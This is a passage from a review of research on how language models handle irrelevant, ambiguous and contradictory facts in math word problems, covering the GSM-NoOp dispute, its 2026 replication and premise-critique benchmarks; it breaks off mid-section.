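The researchers also replaced questions like "How many drones does Yanick have?" with instructions like "Show that Yanick has 5 drones". Even though this gave the models the answer, Llama's efficiency over all statements fell from 60.2% to 45.3% on the problems without overlap, and Qwen2.5-Math's fell from 43.7% to 36.8%. The researchers attribute this to the models having had less practice with this form, which is rare in story problems. If so, familiarity affects how a model searches for a solution, even if it tracks the quantities once it finds the right facts.

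### Do the numbers do the damage?

The added facts in these tests nearly always contain numbers, so a drop in accuracy could come from the numbers or from the interruption by an irrelevant sentence. Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, tried to separate these effects by inserting sentences without numbers into some GSM8K problems and sentences with numbers into others. In a problem about Josh renovating a house for profit, for example, the added sentence could be "He keeps running to exercise" or "He runs 60 meters each sprint".

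The number of sentences they added ranged from one to twice the number in the original problem. The table shows the percent accuracy of five of the thirteen models they tested.

| Model | Original | One sentence, no numbers | One sentence, with numbers | Twice the original, no numbers | Twice the original, with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97.4 | 97.0 | 95.7 | 96.7 | 93.9 |
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 96.1 | 94.3 | 95.2 | 92.2 |
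| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 94.1 | 94.0 | 84.5 | 90.2 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 81.3 | 75.9 | 71.3 | 70.0 | 32.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63.5 | 55.4 | 47.5 | 39.6 | 12.0 |

The sentences without numbers serve as a control for length. At the highest level, they lowered Qwen2.5-Math's accuracy by 4 points, while sentences with numbers lowered it by 27. The strongest models' accuracy changed much less, but o3's error rate still more than doubled, from 2.6% to 6.1%. On the harder AIME 2025 contest problems, o3's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 84.7% with the number-free sentences and to 80.7% with the sentences that contained numbers.

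The two kinds of sentence differ in more than their numbers. Sun and colleagues used GPT-4 to help write the number-free sentences, which were general facts about subjects like history and chemistry, but took the sentences with numbers from other GSM8K problems. A sentence from another story problem fits in more naturally, and a pronoun in it can seem to refer to someone in the new story. This may cause some of the damage. A cleaner comparison would remove only the number, changing "Ben has 6 marbles" to "Ben has some marbles".

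Because the program inserted sentences at random, some of them came after the question. In one case, a problem about ruined castles in Scotland ended with a payment plan and a remark about four people with paintball guns. After calculating the correct number of castles (44), o3 also worked out the total cost of the payment plan ($3,350) and the number of guns (4). The researchers rightly saw this as a failure to filter out irrelevant information, but o3 didn't mix the payments with the castles, so this is another unnecessary calculation that is compatible with tracking quantities.

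Sun and colleagues suspected that the models were relying on memorized solutions. To test this, they deleted the last sentence of each problem, which normally contains the question. The models still gave the original answer 20% to 37% of the time, with GPT-4o doing so most often. Some of these answers may come from memory, but some of the missing questions are easy to guess, as in the similar test by Patel and colleagues.

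### Training models to take fewer detours

To avoid detours, a solver has to judge how useful a step will be before taking it. A\* search, a standard algorithm from 1968, makes this judgment by giving each statement a score:

```
f = w + h
```

Here w is the number of levels of reasoning between the story's facts and the statement, and h is an estimate of how many more levels separate the statement from the goal. The program always continues from the statement with the lowest score. If h is always zero, the program has no information about the goal and works outward from the facts, as in an older method, Dijkstra's algorithm.

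Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training*, used this algorithm to train Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They worked with logic problems rather than story problems, and gave credit only if every step needed for the proof was correct. The models first learned to imitate written records of searches. They then practiced on their own, with one of several rewards. The reward based on A\* was:

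```
reward = (1/2)^((x − s) / s)   if the proof is correct
reward = 0                     otherwise
```

In this formula, x is the sum of the f scores of the statements the model used as premises, and s is the same sum for A\* search. A model whose sum equaled that of A\* got a reward of 1, and one whose sum was twice as high got 1/2.

Before training, both models solved almost none of the problems. Afterward, the larger one reached up to 93.5% accuracy and 97.5% efficiency on ProofWriter, a set of fairly short logic problems. DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model that saw only examples in its prompt, reached 79.6% accuracy and 94.3% efficiency.

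But training for efficiency reduced accuracy. On ProofWriter, a reward for correctness alone produced the most accurate models, while rewards that also counted steps or used A\* scores produced shorter searches. The tradeoff was clearer on DeepRD, a set of longer problems with more possible routes. Models that imitated searches with perfect knowledge of the remaining distance were efficient when they succeeded but succeeded less often. Models that imitated Dijkstra's algorithm, which explores without regard to the goal, were the most accurate on new problems.

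A likely reason is that a perfectly direct search shows a model only the right choices, not the information that made them right. A small model that can't yet tell where a step will lead may do better by exploring. Opedal and colleagues expect more training data to improve accuracy with the direct searches. They didn't test whether the trained models also took fewer detours in stories about shells or parrots.

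## Whether the added facts were really irrelevant: the GSM-NoOp dispute

GSM-NoOp is the best-known test that adds supposedly irrelevant clauses to ordinary English math problems. Its critics say that the clauses were often relevant to the answer, or at least that a sensible reader could think so. Researchers who add a clause to an ordinary English problem have to judge its relevance themselves, whereas a program that writes stories from a formal description can guarantee that an added fact doesn't affect the answer.

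Mirzadeh and colleagues made GSM-NoOp by adding a statement that sounds relevant but requires no arithmetic to the templates in which they had varied names and numbers. In programming, a "no-op" is an instruction that does nothing. In their main example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

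The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the models. The middle column comes from a companion test in which the team added a clause needed to solve the problem, such as a further change in the price of a phone call.

| Model | New names and numbers only | Plus a needed clause | Plus an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 63.4 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.6 | 53.8 | 18.6 |
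| Gemma 2 27B Instruct | 88.3 | 80.7 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 93.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 94.3 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 95.4 | 77.4 |

The often-quoted drop of 65 points is for Phi-3-mini, measured from its 83.7% on the full GSM8K test. Extra length is unlikely to explain the drops, because the middle column shows that GPT-4o's score fell only one point when the added clause required more work, compared with 32 points when it required none. The comparison is rough, because the team didn't design the two kinds of clause as matched pairs, but the gap is very large.

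Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models turn statements into operations without understanding them. They noticed, for example, that models tended to treat "discount" as multiplication whatever the context. In their view, models mostly match patterns rather than reason formally, and the problems used to train them contained only the information needed for a solution. On this account, the model subtracts because "but five of them were smaller" resembles many training sentences that called for subtraction.

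These scores depend on a fairly small number of separate clauses. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, describe GSM-NoOp as 50 sets of 100 questions, each set filling in the same 100 templates, so a badly chosen clause would spoil 50 questions. If GPT-4o followed the misleading clause every time, badly chosen clauses in about a third of the templates would be enough to account for its whole drop in score.

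### Why a reader might count the detail

People who write math problems usually mention things for a reason. If Oliver's small kiwis make no difference, it is odd to mention them, and odder to introduce them with "but". A reader might reasonably guess that he threw them away, or that the question is about kiwis worth keeping. According to this reply, a model that answers 185 has followed the story correctly and then guessed what the writer meant.

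How well the reply works depends on the clause. Two of the published examples make this clear.

In one problem, a café sells sourdough loaves for $9 and muffins for $3, and the buyer takes ten of each. The question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $90 − $30 = $60. Both o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $63 − $24 = $39. One of the solutions includes an explanation that the calculation is for the cost of what the buyer keeps. The reply is strong here because the clause is part of the question and begins with "if", so a reader who ignores it has to treat a stated condition as meaningless.

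In the other example, Liam buys school supplies that come to $291 at today's prices. Prices were 10% lower last year because of inflation, and the question is how much he should pay now. OpenAI's o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90. The reply doesn't justify this answer, because even a reader convinced that the inflation must matter has no reason to charge Liam last year's prices today.

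The kiwis fall somewhere between. Small kiwis are still kiwis, and neither model gave a reason for leaving them out.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had already run an experiment that bears on this reply. They put eight worked examples from GSM-NoOp in the prompt, each with a correct solution that ignored the added statement. A model that had merely assumed every detail matters could have learned from these examples that some details in this test don't. Llama 3 8B did no better with them, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. This counts against the reply, but only for two small models, which may have been poor at using hints of any kind.

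In another version, the eight examples were variants of the test question itself, without the added statement. The main models' scores again hardly changed, although some weaker models improved a lot. This version is harder to interpret because a reader who first sees a clause in the ninth variant of a question could easily take it to be the point of the change. The result is also hard to explain with the simplest pattern-matching account, since copying the examples' steps with the new numbers would have given the right answer.

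### The 2026 replication

Apple never released GSM-NoOp, so a team repeating the test in March 2026 needed new misleading statements. They took 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, ten from each template. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, was shown the three published examples and added a misleading statement to each question. This gave 945 usable questions.

The team then had two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, label every added statement as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. For the main analysis, they kept only the 117 statements (12.4%) that GPT-5.5 labeled truly irrelevant.

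One of the statements that survived says that a store gives 15% off purchases of 50 or more anchors, in a problem where the customer buys too few to qualify. The discount therefore doesn't apply, whatever the writer intended. One that GPT-5.5 rejected says that officials reviewed three of Qasim's baskets and confirmed them as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers. This is worse than ambiguous, because if the three baskets went into his total as 3-pointers, the total is 3 points too high, and a solver who ignores the correction gives a wrong answer that matches the answer key.

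The team then tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On all 945 questions, scores fell about as much as they had in 2024. On the 117 audited questions, they fell by only 0 to 2 percentage points, and every drop was small enough to be due to chance. The team concluded that the models had reasonably treated the added information as possibly relevant.

GPT-4o's result is the most informative because the team tested the version that was current when the original paper came out. Its small drop therefore can't be due to later improvements in the model. The same model does badly or well depending on which clauses the problems include.

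### How much the audit settles

Precision is the smallest of the worries about this result. If a model gets about 97% of 117 questions right, the 95% margin of error is

```
1.96 × √(0.97 × 0.03 / 117) ≈ 0.031
```

or about 3 points either way. The true margin is probably wider, because some of the 117 questions may share a template. Even so, GPT-4o's original drop was about ten times as large, and nothing like it could hide in a margin of this size. A modest effect could. When Sun and colleagues added one sentence with numbers to GSM8K problems, GPT-4o lost 2 points, which 117 questions could not reliably detect.

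A more serious problem is that the replication didn't use Apple's clauses. The replication team argue that their unaudited questions must resemble Apple's because both sets lowered scores by about the same amount. But two sets of questions can lower scores equally for different reasons, and Apple's researchers may have written fewer clauses like the one about Qasim's baskets. At least one of Apple's three published examples, the one about inflation, has a clear answer that o1-preview got wrong.

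The auditors didn't agree very well either. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the clauses and Opus kept 36%. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the kappa describes the decision to keep or reject, these figures imply that Opus also kept nearly nine in ten of the clauses that GPT-5.5 kept, and that they disagreed mostly about how strict to be. The drops were also indistinguishable from zero under Opus's looser standard, where with some 340 questions the margin of error is closer to 2 points. This is the best evidence that the result doesn't depend on an unusually severe auditor, although Opus had also written the clauses and was one of the models tested.

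The hardest objection to answer is that the audit may have removed exactly the clauses that reveal the weakness. A language model that judges whether a clause might mislead "a reasonable solver" is likely to flag clauses that would mislead the model itself. If models share a tendency to use every number, the auditor will flag the clauses that trigger it, and the solvers will then do well on what remains. The replication team take the close match between the auditor's labels and the solvers' mistakes as a sign that the models were responding sensibly to unclear instructions, but a shared weakness would produce the same match.

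Some of the rejected clauses show that this worry is not just theoretical. GPT-5.5 rejected a remark that some items were on sale for €12 each last month, and another that bags of the same kind contained 8 kilograms last season. Most adults would ignore both if the problem gives the current price or weight. Yet the auditor kept a statement that Luis took three unpaid days off in February, which is irrelevant for the same reason because the problem is about a later period. The standard it applied to last month's sale would probably also have excluded the inflation clause that misled o1-preview.

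Both teams' grading method may have exaggerated the unaudited drop. The replication team followed the original paper in taking the last number in a response as the answer, so a model that pointed out the ambiguity by writing that Oliver has 190 kiwis, or 185 without the small ones, would have been marked wrong.

The replication shows that GPT-4o can ignore a plainly irrelevant clause, and that a large part of its drop in accuracy on clauses in this style comes from material that isn't plainly irrelevant. It leaves open how much of the rest of the drop comes from reasonable interpretation. It also doesn't cover the small models of 2024, which had the largest drops. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026), another critical study, re-examined the effects of new names and numbers in many of those models but left out the irrelevant clauses.

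### Distractions in other settings

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) introduced NoisyBench, a benchmark that surrounds tasks with distracting material. Even random documents sharply lowered the accuracy of strong reasoning models. This is hard to explain if models are only guessing at the writer's intentions, since nobody would take a random document as a hint, as they might take "but five of them were smaller". Still, these tasks are very different from short word problems about kiwis, and adding many documents causes other difficulties.

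*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added red herrings, passages with no bearing on the answer, to 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam and tested 38 models on them. The red herrings lowered accuracy, and models that reason by default lost about as much as models with no reasoning mode. The paper's claim that reasoning "confers no protection" is stronger than its results support. Models with no reasoning mode lost an estimated 2.6 points more, with a standard error of 3.0, so the data are also consistent with reasoning reducing the loss by as much as 8 points. Readers of exam questions have good reason to think that every detail counts, so the reply applies to this study as well.

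### Checking distractors by machine

The replication team's audit removed clauses that might mislead a reasonable solver. By contrast, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, built a procedure to produce distractions that are harder to spot. They thought earlier ones were too obvious, such as the humidity in a pet shop when the question is about cats.

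Their procedure uses GPT-3.5 Turbo throughout:

1. The model adds a condition to a GSM8K problem and tries to leave the solution unchanged.
2. It checks that the condition introduces a new value or quantitative relationship.
3. It checks that the problem has become harder.
4. It checks that the condition fits the story and doesn't contradict it.
5. It checks for faults such as ambiguous pronouns, new background stories or a changed line of reasoning.

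When a condition fails, the model gets an explanation of the failure and tries again.

Some of the results are very good. In one problem, Albert buys two large pizzas with 16 slices each and two small ones with 8 each, and the added fact is that a medium pizza has 12 slices. The number is tempting and appears in the middle of the story, but Albert has no medium pizza, so the answer is 48 on any reading. The checks also caught an error in a problem about saving for a wallet. The added condition gave Betty another $2 from her grandparents, which would have reduced the amount she still needed from $5 to $3.

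The checker can also make serious mistakes. It rejected a problem about lottery tickets with a comment about a three-digit serial number, but the printed problem has no serial number. The same comment then describes the condition as irrelevant and distracting, as it was meant to be.

Llama 2 7B scored 62.0% on the original problems and 40.2% on the new ones, a larger drop than on two earlier datasets. Yang and colleagues present this as a sign that their problems are of higher quality. But an ambiguous clause, or one that changes the answer, also lowers the score. They kept the original solutions as the answer key, so if a clause changed the answer and the checks missed it, a model that answered correctly would be marked wrong. They also forbade phrases such as "but it isn't counted in", which makes ambiguity more likely because such phrases would tell the reader what to do with the extra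 fact.

Selecting clauses for difficulty will tend to let in unfair ones, while filtering out anything tempting will tend to leave the easy ones. Models can fail on a clause because it is tempting or because it is unclear, so telling the two apart requires a separate judgment of what the sentence means.

### Irrelevant in the graph, ambiguous in English

A story world model may seem to supply that judgment, since a program can check whether a shortest proof uses a fact without asking anyone's opinion. But the formal definition of irrelevance applies to a graph, and the language model gets a sentence. Take this version of the shell problem:

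> Ana has 12 shells. Ben has 5 more shells than Ana. Ben gives Ana 4 shells, but 2 of them are broken. How many shells does Ana have now?

In MathWorld, the broken shells can have their own container, with Ana as the owner, "broken" as the attribute and 2 as the quantity. The question refers to all of Ana's shells, so the shortest proof is 12 + 4 = 16, which does not use the broken shells.

Now suppose a reader assumes that broken shells don't count. In that reader's graph, the question is about Ana's unbroken shells, and a part-whole relation makes the broken and unbroken shells add up to 16. The answer is 14, and the proof requires the fact about the broken shells. The definition clearly determines whether that fact is relevant in each of the two graphs, but not which graph correctly represents the English text.

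The ambiguity arises when the added detail describes things that the question counts. "Carla has 9 shells" doesn't cause it, because no ordinary reading subtracts Carla's shells from Ana's. Facts like this still lowered accuracy in most of the models that Opedal and colleagues tested. Yang, Huang and colleagues, in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, also added distractions to a symbolic graph before converting it to text, and found that the distractions affected both the models' choice of reasoning path and their arithmetic. Ambiguity therefore can't fully explain distraction, at least in weaker models.

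Researchers could test the reply by changing the question to "How many shells, broken or not, does Ana have now?" If a model subtracted the 2 broken shells because the original question was ambiguous, it should now answer 16. If it still answers 14, the ambiguity doesn't explain its mistake.

### What human answers would settle

Both teams make claims about how a sensible person would read these problems, but neither tested the problems on people. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue in an appendix that people with scratch paper rarely make mistakes on simple grade-school questions. That may be true of the arithmetic, but the dispute is about how people would interpret the added facts.

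The experiment would cost little, since it would need only several dozen adults to solve each problem with and without the added clause, using pen and paper and with no warning about trick questions. A model's answer of 185 to the kiwi problem would be a misreading if nearly all of them answered 190, but the answer key would be at fault if a third of them answered 185. Researchers could then check whether models fail on the same clauses as people do. The 828 clauses that GPT-5.5 didn't keep would be more useful for this than the 117 it kept, because the 828 include Qasim's baskets and last month's sale price.

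A model's answer wouldn't be reasonable just because people gave the same one. The children who calculated the ship captain's age from the sheep and goats may also have assumed that a problem mentions numbers for a reason, yet psychologists treat their answers as a failure to think about the situation. Participants would therefore have to explain their answers. Their explanations would show whether they subtracted 5 because they pictured the story and thought Oliver probably threw the small kiwis away, or only because there was a 5 in the sentence.

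## Adding facts that contradict the story

An irrelevant fact leaves the correct answer as it was, whereas an inconsistent fact leaves the story without a correct answer. A simple way to build an inconsistent fact is to state a quantity that the story already determines, but with the wrong value:

> Ana has 12 shells. Ben has 5 more shells than Ana. Ben gives Ana 4 shells. Before the gift, Ben had 19 shells. How many shells does Ben have now?

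If x is Ben's number before the gift and z is his number afterward, the story gives three equations:

12 + 5 = x

x = 19

x − 4 = z

The first two statements can't both be true, so the equations have no solution. In the timestamped version of the formalism, Ben has both 17 and 19 shells at time 1. If he had 19 shells last week instead, the story would be consistent, because he could have lost two since then.

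| Response | How a model could reach it |
|---|---|
| 13 | Calculate 17 for Ben and ignore the stated 19, or follow the cue rule |
| 15 | Start from the stated 19 and ignore the comparison with Ana |
| 32 | Add 12, 5 and 19, then subtract 4 |
| An objection | Calculate 17 and compare it with the stated 19 |

The answer 13 says little about tracking, because the cue rule skips the added sentence and also produces 13.

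A model that answers 15 could have tracked every quantity it used and still missed the contradiction. The shortest proof is now 19 − 4, so a solver that calculates only what it needs never adds 12 and 5. Finding the contradiction takes that extra calculation, and Opedal and colleagues' efficiency measure penalizes calculations that the question doesn't require.

If the model objects and mentions 17, that is much better evidence of tracking, because 17 appears nowhere in the text. The natural matched control is the same problem with 19 changed to 17. The extra sentence is then true but redundant, so the answer is 13 and any objection is a false alarm.

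### Contradictory, impossible, incomplete and absurd stories

Researchers often test contradictions together with other kinds of faulty or strange problem, which call for different responses.

| Kind of problem | Change to the original shell problem | Result of the equations | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Ben had 19 shells before the gift | No solution | Report the conflict |
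| Impossible transfer | Ben gives Ana 40 shells | −23 | Point out that Ben has only 17 |
| Missing fact | Remove "Ana has 12 shells" | Many solutions | Ask for Ana's number, or answer in terms of it |
| Absurd scenario | Ana and Ben are unicorns | 13 | Answer 13 |

When a fact is missing, a model can still answer that Ben ends up with one more shell than Ana had at first. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) calls this a conditional formulation and prefers either it or a request for the missing number to a bare refusal.

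The boundaries between these kinds depend on unstated assumptions. In *From Blind Solvers to Logical Thinkers*, Rahman, Ye and colleagues (2024) give the example of Lily, who received 3 cookies yesterday, ate 5 for breakfast and received 3 more today. They consider this impossible, but the text doesn't say that Lily had no other cookies. In the earlier problem about Zack's marbles, readers have to assume that he already owned some. If Lily may also have had some cookies already, her problem is missing a fact rather than describing an impossible event.

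### An early test of "blind solvers"

Rahman and colleagues tested whether models would object to faulty problems without being warned. They had GPT-4 turn 2,000 valid problems from MATH, a standard set of secondary-school problems, into unsolvable ones. GPT-4 then tried to solve each new problem, saw an explanation of the supposed fault, and judged whether the problem was faulty. The researchers kept the 635 problems that GPT-4 recognized as faulty only after seeing the explanation. Two people checked these and confirmed that 363 were faulty.

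That last step shows that letting a model certify a contradiction is risky. Even when given an explanation, GPT-4 had accepted 272 problems that turned out to be solvable. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) uses a similar check to build training problems. If DeepSeek-R1 can't find a planted contradiction on its own, it gets the plan for the contradiction and judges the problem again. A story world model avoids this risk because a program can prove that the equations have no solution.

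Of the ten models tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro did best, identifying 33.3% of the faulty problems. GPT-4 identified 31.4% and Llama 3 70B only 7.2%. The set contains only problems that GPT-4 had already missed, so these results can't be used to estimate how often 2024 models missed ordinary faulty problems. GPT-4 caught nearly a third of them the second time, which suggests that chance played a large part in which faults it identified.

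One problem says that the squares of two consecutive even numbers differ by 58 and asks for the sum of the numbers. If the smaller number is n, the difference is 4n + 4, so n would have to be 13.5, which isn't even, and the problem has no solution. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro both reached 13.5 but gave even numbers anyway. GPT-4 Turbo flagged that 13.5 isn't even, then redid the algebra incorrectly and settled on 28 and 30. Gemini 1.5 Pro adjusted its answer to 12 and 14.

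### Asking models to check

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, measured how much it helps to warn models about flawed premises. Their Premise Critique benchmark has 1,200 flawed problems at three levels of difficulty, the easiest drawn from GSM8K. Each also comes in a sound version and in a flawed version with an instruction to check the premises and report any errors.

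GPT-4.1 created the flaws in several ways. For a direct contradiction, it kept the original statements and inserted an altered copy of one at a random place. In one such problem, a school has both twice as many and three times as many boys as girls. For a contradictory inference, GPT-4.1 derived a conclusion from the statements, altered it and inserted the altered version, as with the 19 shells in the shell problem. In the other half of the benchmark, the model has to finish or explain a worked solution that contains mistakes.

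Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, judged whether each response pointed out the flaw. The table gives the percentage that did, for some of the fifteen models.

| Model | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.0 | 57.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5 | 68.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6 | 67.7 |
| o4-mini | 4.0 | 74.2 |

o4-mini did worst of all fifteen models without a warning, but second best with one. Its low score therefore can't have been due to an inability to find the flaws.

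The models caught direct contradictions most often, with DeepSeek-V3 above 55%, and did worse on contradictory inferences. A solver that relies partly on surface features and a quantity tracker that calculates no more than it needs would both show this pattern. Either can detect two nearly identical sentences with different numbers without calculating anything, but can detect that 19 shells is wrong only after working out that there should be 17.

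Some of the supposed contradictions also don't change the answer. In one problem, Sarah spends $300 on books at $15 each and shares them among four children, and an added sentence says the amounts are in euros. DeepSeek-V3 answered that each child gets 5 books. Li and colleagues present this as a failure, although the answer is right in any currency.

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, went further than a warning by offering "INCONSISTENT" as a possible answer. Their test used imaginary maps rather than word problems. Models read a list of contradictory relations between places, such as how far east and north one place is of another. GPT-4o detected the contradiction in 15.0% of 380 samples, DeepSeek-R1 in 58.4%, o1-mini in 91.3% and o4-mini in 99.0%.

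Those differences reflect how well the models can combine relations in the first place. When the relations between successive places were consistent, GPT-4o got about 72% of the positions wrong and DeepSeek-R1 about 26%, while o4-mini made almost no mistakes. A model that can't work out where a chain of relations leads can't tell that the chain conflicts with another relation. Missing the contradiction is better evidence of poor tracking here than in the shell problem, because the prompt told the models that the relations might be inconsistent.

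Newer models still show the gap between solving and checking. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) put contradictory facts into tax cases, such as a couple who file both jointly and separately in the same year. When solving the cases, the models withheld an answer in 0 to 15% of them. When asked to verify the facts, the four most accurate models flagged 75 to 83% of them. For the couple, GPT-5 mini calculated a tax of $6,621, the same as without the contradiction, but correctly named the conflict when asked to check.

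Models seem to treat problems as sound by default, and a warning helps partly by changing how they interpret the task. Rahman and colleagues tested this by giving models a false hint that the faulty problems were valid. They concluded that such hints easily mislead models, but the hint made little difference compared with no hint. GPT-4's score fell from 31.4% to 28.1%, and Gemini's hardly changed. A correct hint raised Gemini's score to 95.9%, though a model that accepted the hint without checking would have scored 100%.

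### Pairing each flawed problem with a sound one

A model may miss a flaw because it can't do the mathematics. To account for this, *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) pairs 1,129 flawed problems with the sound originals. DeepSeek-R1 created the flawed versions by making small edits to problems from GSM8K and three harder collections, and people checked the results. In one original, Zaid earns $6,000, spends two-thirds on rent, donates a quarter of what remains and gives his daughter $700, which leaves him with $800. In the flawed version, he donates three-quarters of the remainder, which leaves him with −$200.

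The set covers missing information, illogical scenarios, false assumptions, misused units and contradictory conditions. Contradictions make up about 29% of it. (The paper's overall figure of 41% is an average of the four collections that ignores their very different sizes.)

DeepSeek-V3 graded the responses, giving full credit for a clear explanation of the flaw with a valid correction and half credit for a vague or partial one. The absolute score is the average credit. The relative score counts only problems whose original version the tested model can solve. The table shows the scores of four of the nineteen models, in percent.

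| Model | Originals solved | Absolute score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 89.4 | 26.7 | 27.6 |
| GPT-4o | 86.3 | 60.7 | 62.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.9 | 81.5 | 82.4 |
| Grok 3 (reasoning) | 94.2 | 89.1 | 90.1 |

The two scores are almost the same for every model in the table, so very little of the failure comes from being unable to solve the original problem. Training for mathematics didn't help. Qwen2.5-Math 7B solved more originals than the general-purpose Qwen2.5 7B (89.4% against 85.8%) but had a much lower absolute score (26.7% against 42.9%). It may have learned from thousands of well-posed exercises that every problem has an answer.

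GPT-4o scored 60.7% here and 11.0% on the Premise Critique benchmark, both times without a warning that the problems might be flawed. The two tests use different flaws, judges and rules for partial credit, and half of the Premise Critique problems concern mistakes in someone's working. A figure for how often GPT-4o detects bad premises therefore means very little without the problem set and scoring rule.

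### Why models notice gaps more readily than conflicts

If the shell problem leaves out Ana's 12 shells, a solver can't calculate Ben's number and has to ask for the missing fact, guess or give up. Adding a contradictory fact instead gives the solver an extra route to an answer. A solver can then reach a final answer from 12 and 5 or from 19.

*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) tested whether models are less likely to check a premise when they can use it to answer the question. Madiraju gave each GSM8K problem a new question that couldn't be answered from the original text, and added an unsupported premise. Some premises were useless, as in "Given that Jones was born in Ohio, what is the total in dollars?", while others supplied a price, as in "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3". In this example, the model responded to the useless premise by saying that the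 problem contained no financial information. With the invented price, it multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42.

The same thing happened in all four models, which had between 2 and 26 billion parameters. When the premise was about someone in the story, the smallest model flagged 85% of the questions with useless premises and 55% of those with usable ones, while the largest flagged 91% and 79%. Madiraju acknowledges that accepting the price is a reasonable way to cooperate with someone who says "given that". Because these premises add to the story without contradicting it, the experiment shows when models check a premise but doesn't show that they fail to check when they should.

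Madiraju ran a test that comes closer to a real contradiction, either deleting a value in the middle of a written solution or replacing it with a wrong one. The smallest model recovered the correct answer 77.5% of the time after a deletion but only 22.5% of the time after a replacement, even though it could have checked the wrong value against the problem.

Models also handle missing information poorly. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that seven reasoning models were worse than people at declining questions that lacked necessary information. The models wrote at least as much working for those questions as for answerable ones, although a solver could stop as soon as it found the gap. Contradictions have a similar effect. On the easier Premise Critique problems, o3-mini's responses were 3.9 times as long for flawed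 problems as for sound ones, yet it pointed out only 14.4% of the flaws across the whole benchmark.

### People who answer senseless problems

Education researchers think some of the children who calculated the ship captain's age from the numbers of sheep and goats knew the answer made no sense, but had learned that they are expected to give a number in math lessons. The researchers call this the suspension of sense-making.

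Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, gave 39 classic problems of this sort to five OpenAI models, five times each, and classified the answers by hand. When a problem had no sensible answer, the model had to decline to answer or openly repair the problem for its response to count as acceptable. Remarking that something was odd and then calculating anyway didn't count. The share of acceptable answers rose from 51.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 71.8% for GPT-4.1, 79.5% for o3 and 80.0% for GPT-5.

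Much of the improvement came from problems that have an answer if the solver considers the setting. For example, Steve can saw only eight 1-meter planks from four 2.5-meter planks, not ten, because the half-meter pieces left over can't be joined. GPT-3.5 accounted for the setting in 47% of such problems and o3 in 85%. Performance improved less on senseless problems. On these, all five models declined to answer about a third of the time, mostly when the question plainly had nothing to do with the numbers, and o3 still calculated an answer in 29% of cases.

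Even GPT-3.5 declined to give the captain's age. The problem has been famous among educators since 1980, so a model could have learned the right response from text about it.

The review concludes that language models translate words directly into calculations without building a model of the situation, partly because they produce text one token at a time. But producing text this way doesn't determine what a language model represents internally. Answering 36 isn't decisive evidence either, because a child who gives that answer can presumably still picture a ship.

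Adults also miss faults in word problems. Rahman and colleagues gave 15 graduate students ten of their faulty problems each, with no hint that anything was wrong and up to 72 hours to work on them. The students identified 21.3% of the faults, and the ten models averaged 19.7%. The problems were hard and had been chosen because GPT-4 missed them, so the result doesn't show how adults would handle Ben's 19 shells. But failing to object isn't enough to establish that a solver works by pattern matching, unless one is willing to say the same of the students.

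### Noticing a problem and answering it anyway

When a model answers 15 without comment, it may have failed to detect the conflict. It may also have detected the conflict and given a number because the problem asked for one, or treated one of the facts as a misprint and corrected it.

The working of reasoning models sometimes shows which of these happened. In one Premise Critique problem, Mariah uses a quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn, which is 91 yards, and her grandmother uses half, but the text also says that Mariah used 182 yards. DeepSeek-R1 returned to the conflict repeatedly in its working, then ignored the fraction and answered 364 yards for the two of them. Its final answer left out both the inconsistency and the total of 273 yards that the other reading gives. Li and colleagues suspect that o3-mini and o4-mini did so badly without a warning because they also resolved contradictions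 without reporting them.

The best evidence on recent models comes from engineering. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved*, tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair contains a problem and a flawed version that differs in one value or assumption. Two independent numerical methods confirmed that the flawed version is physically impossible. The prompt didn't mention flaws, but every reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve".

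One of their problems works just like the shell problem. A beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down, and the loads imply that its left end lifts by 3.49 millimeters. The flawed version reports a gauge reading of 2.84 millimeters downward at that end. Four models responded in four ways:

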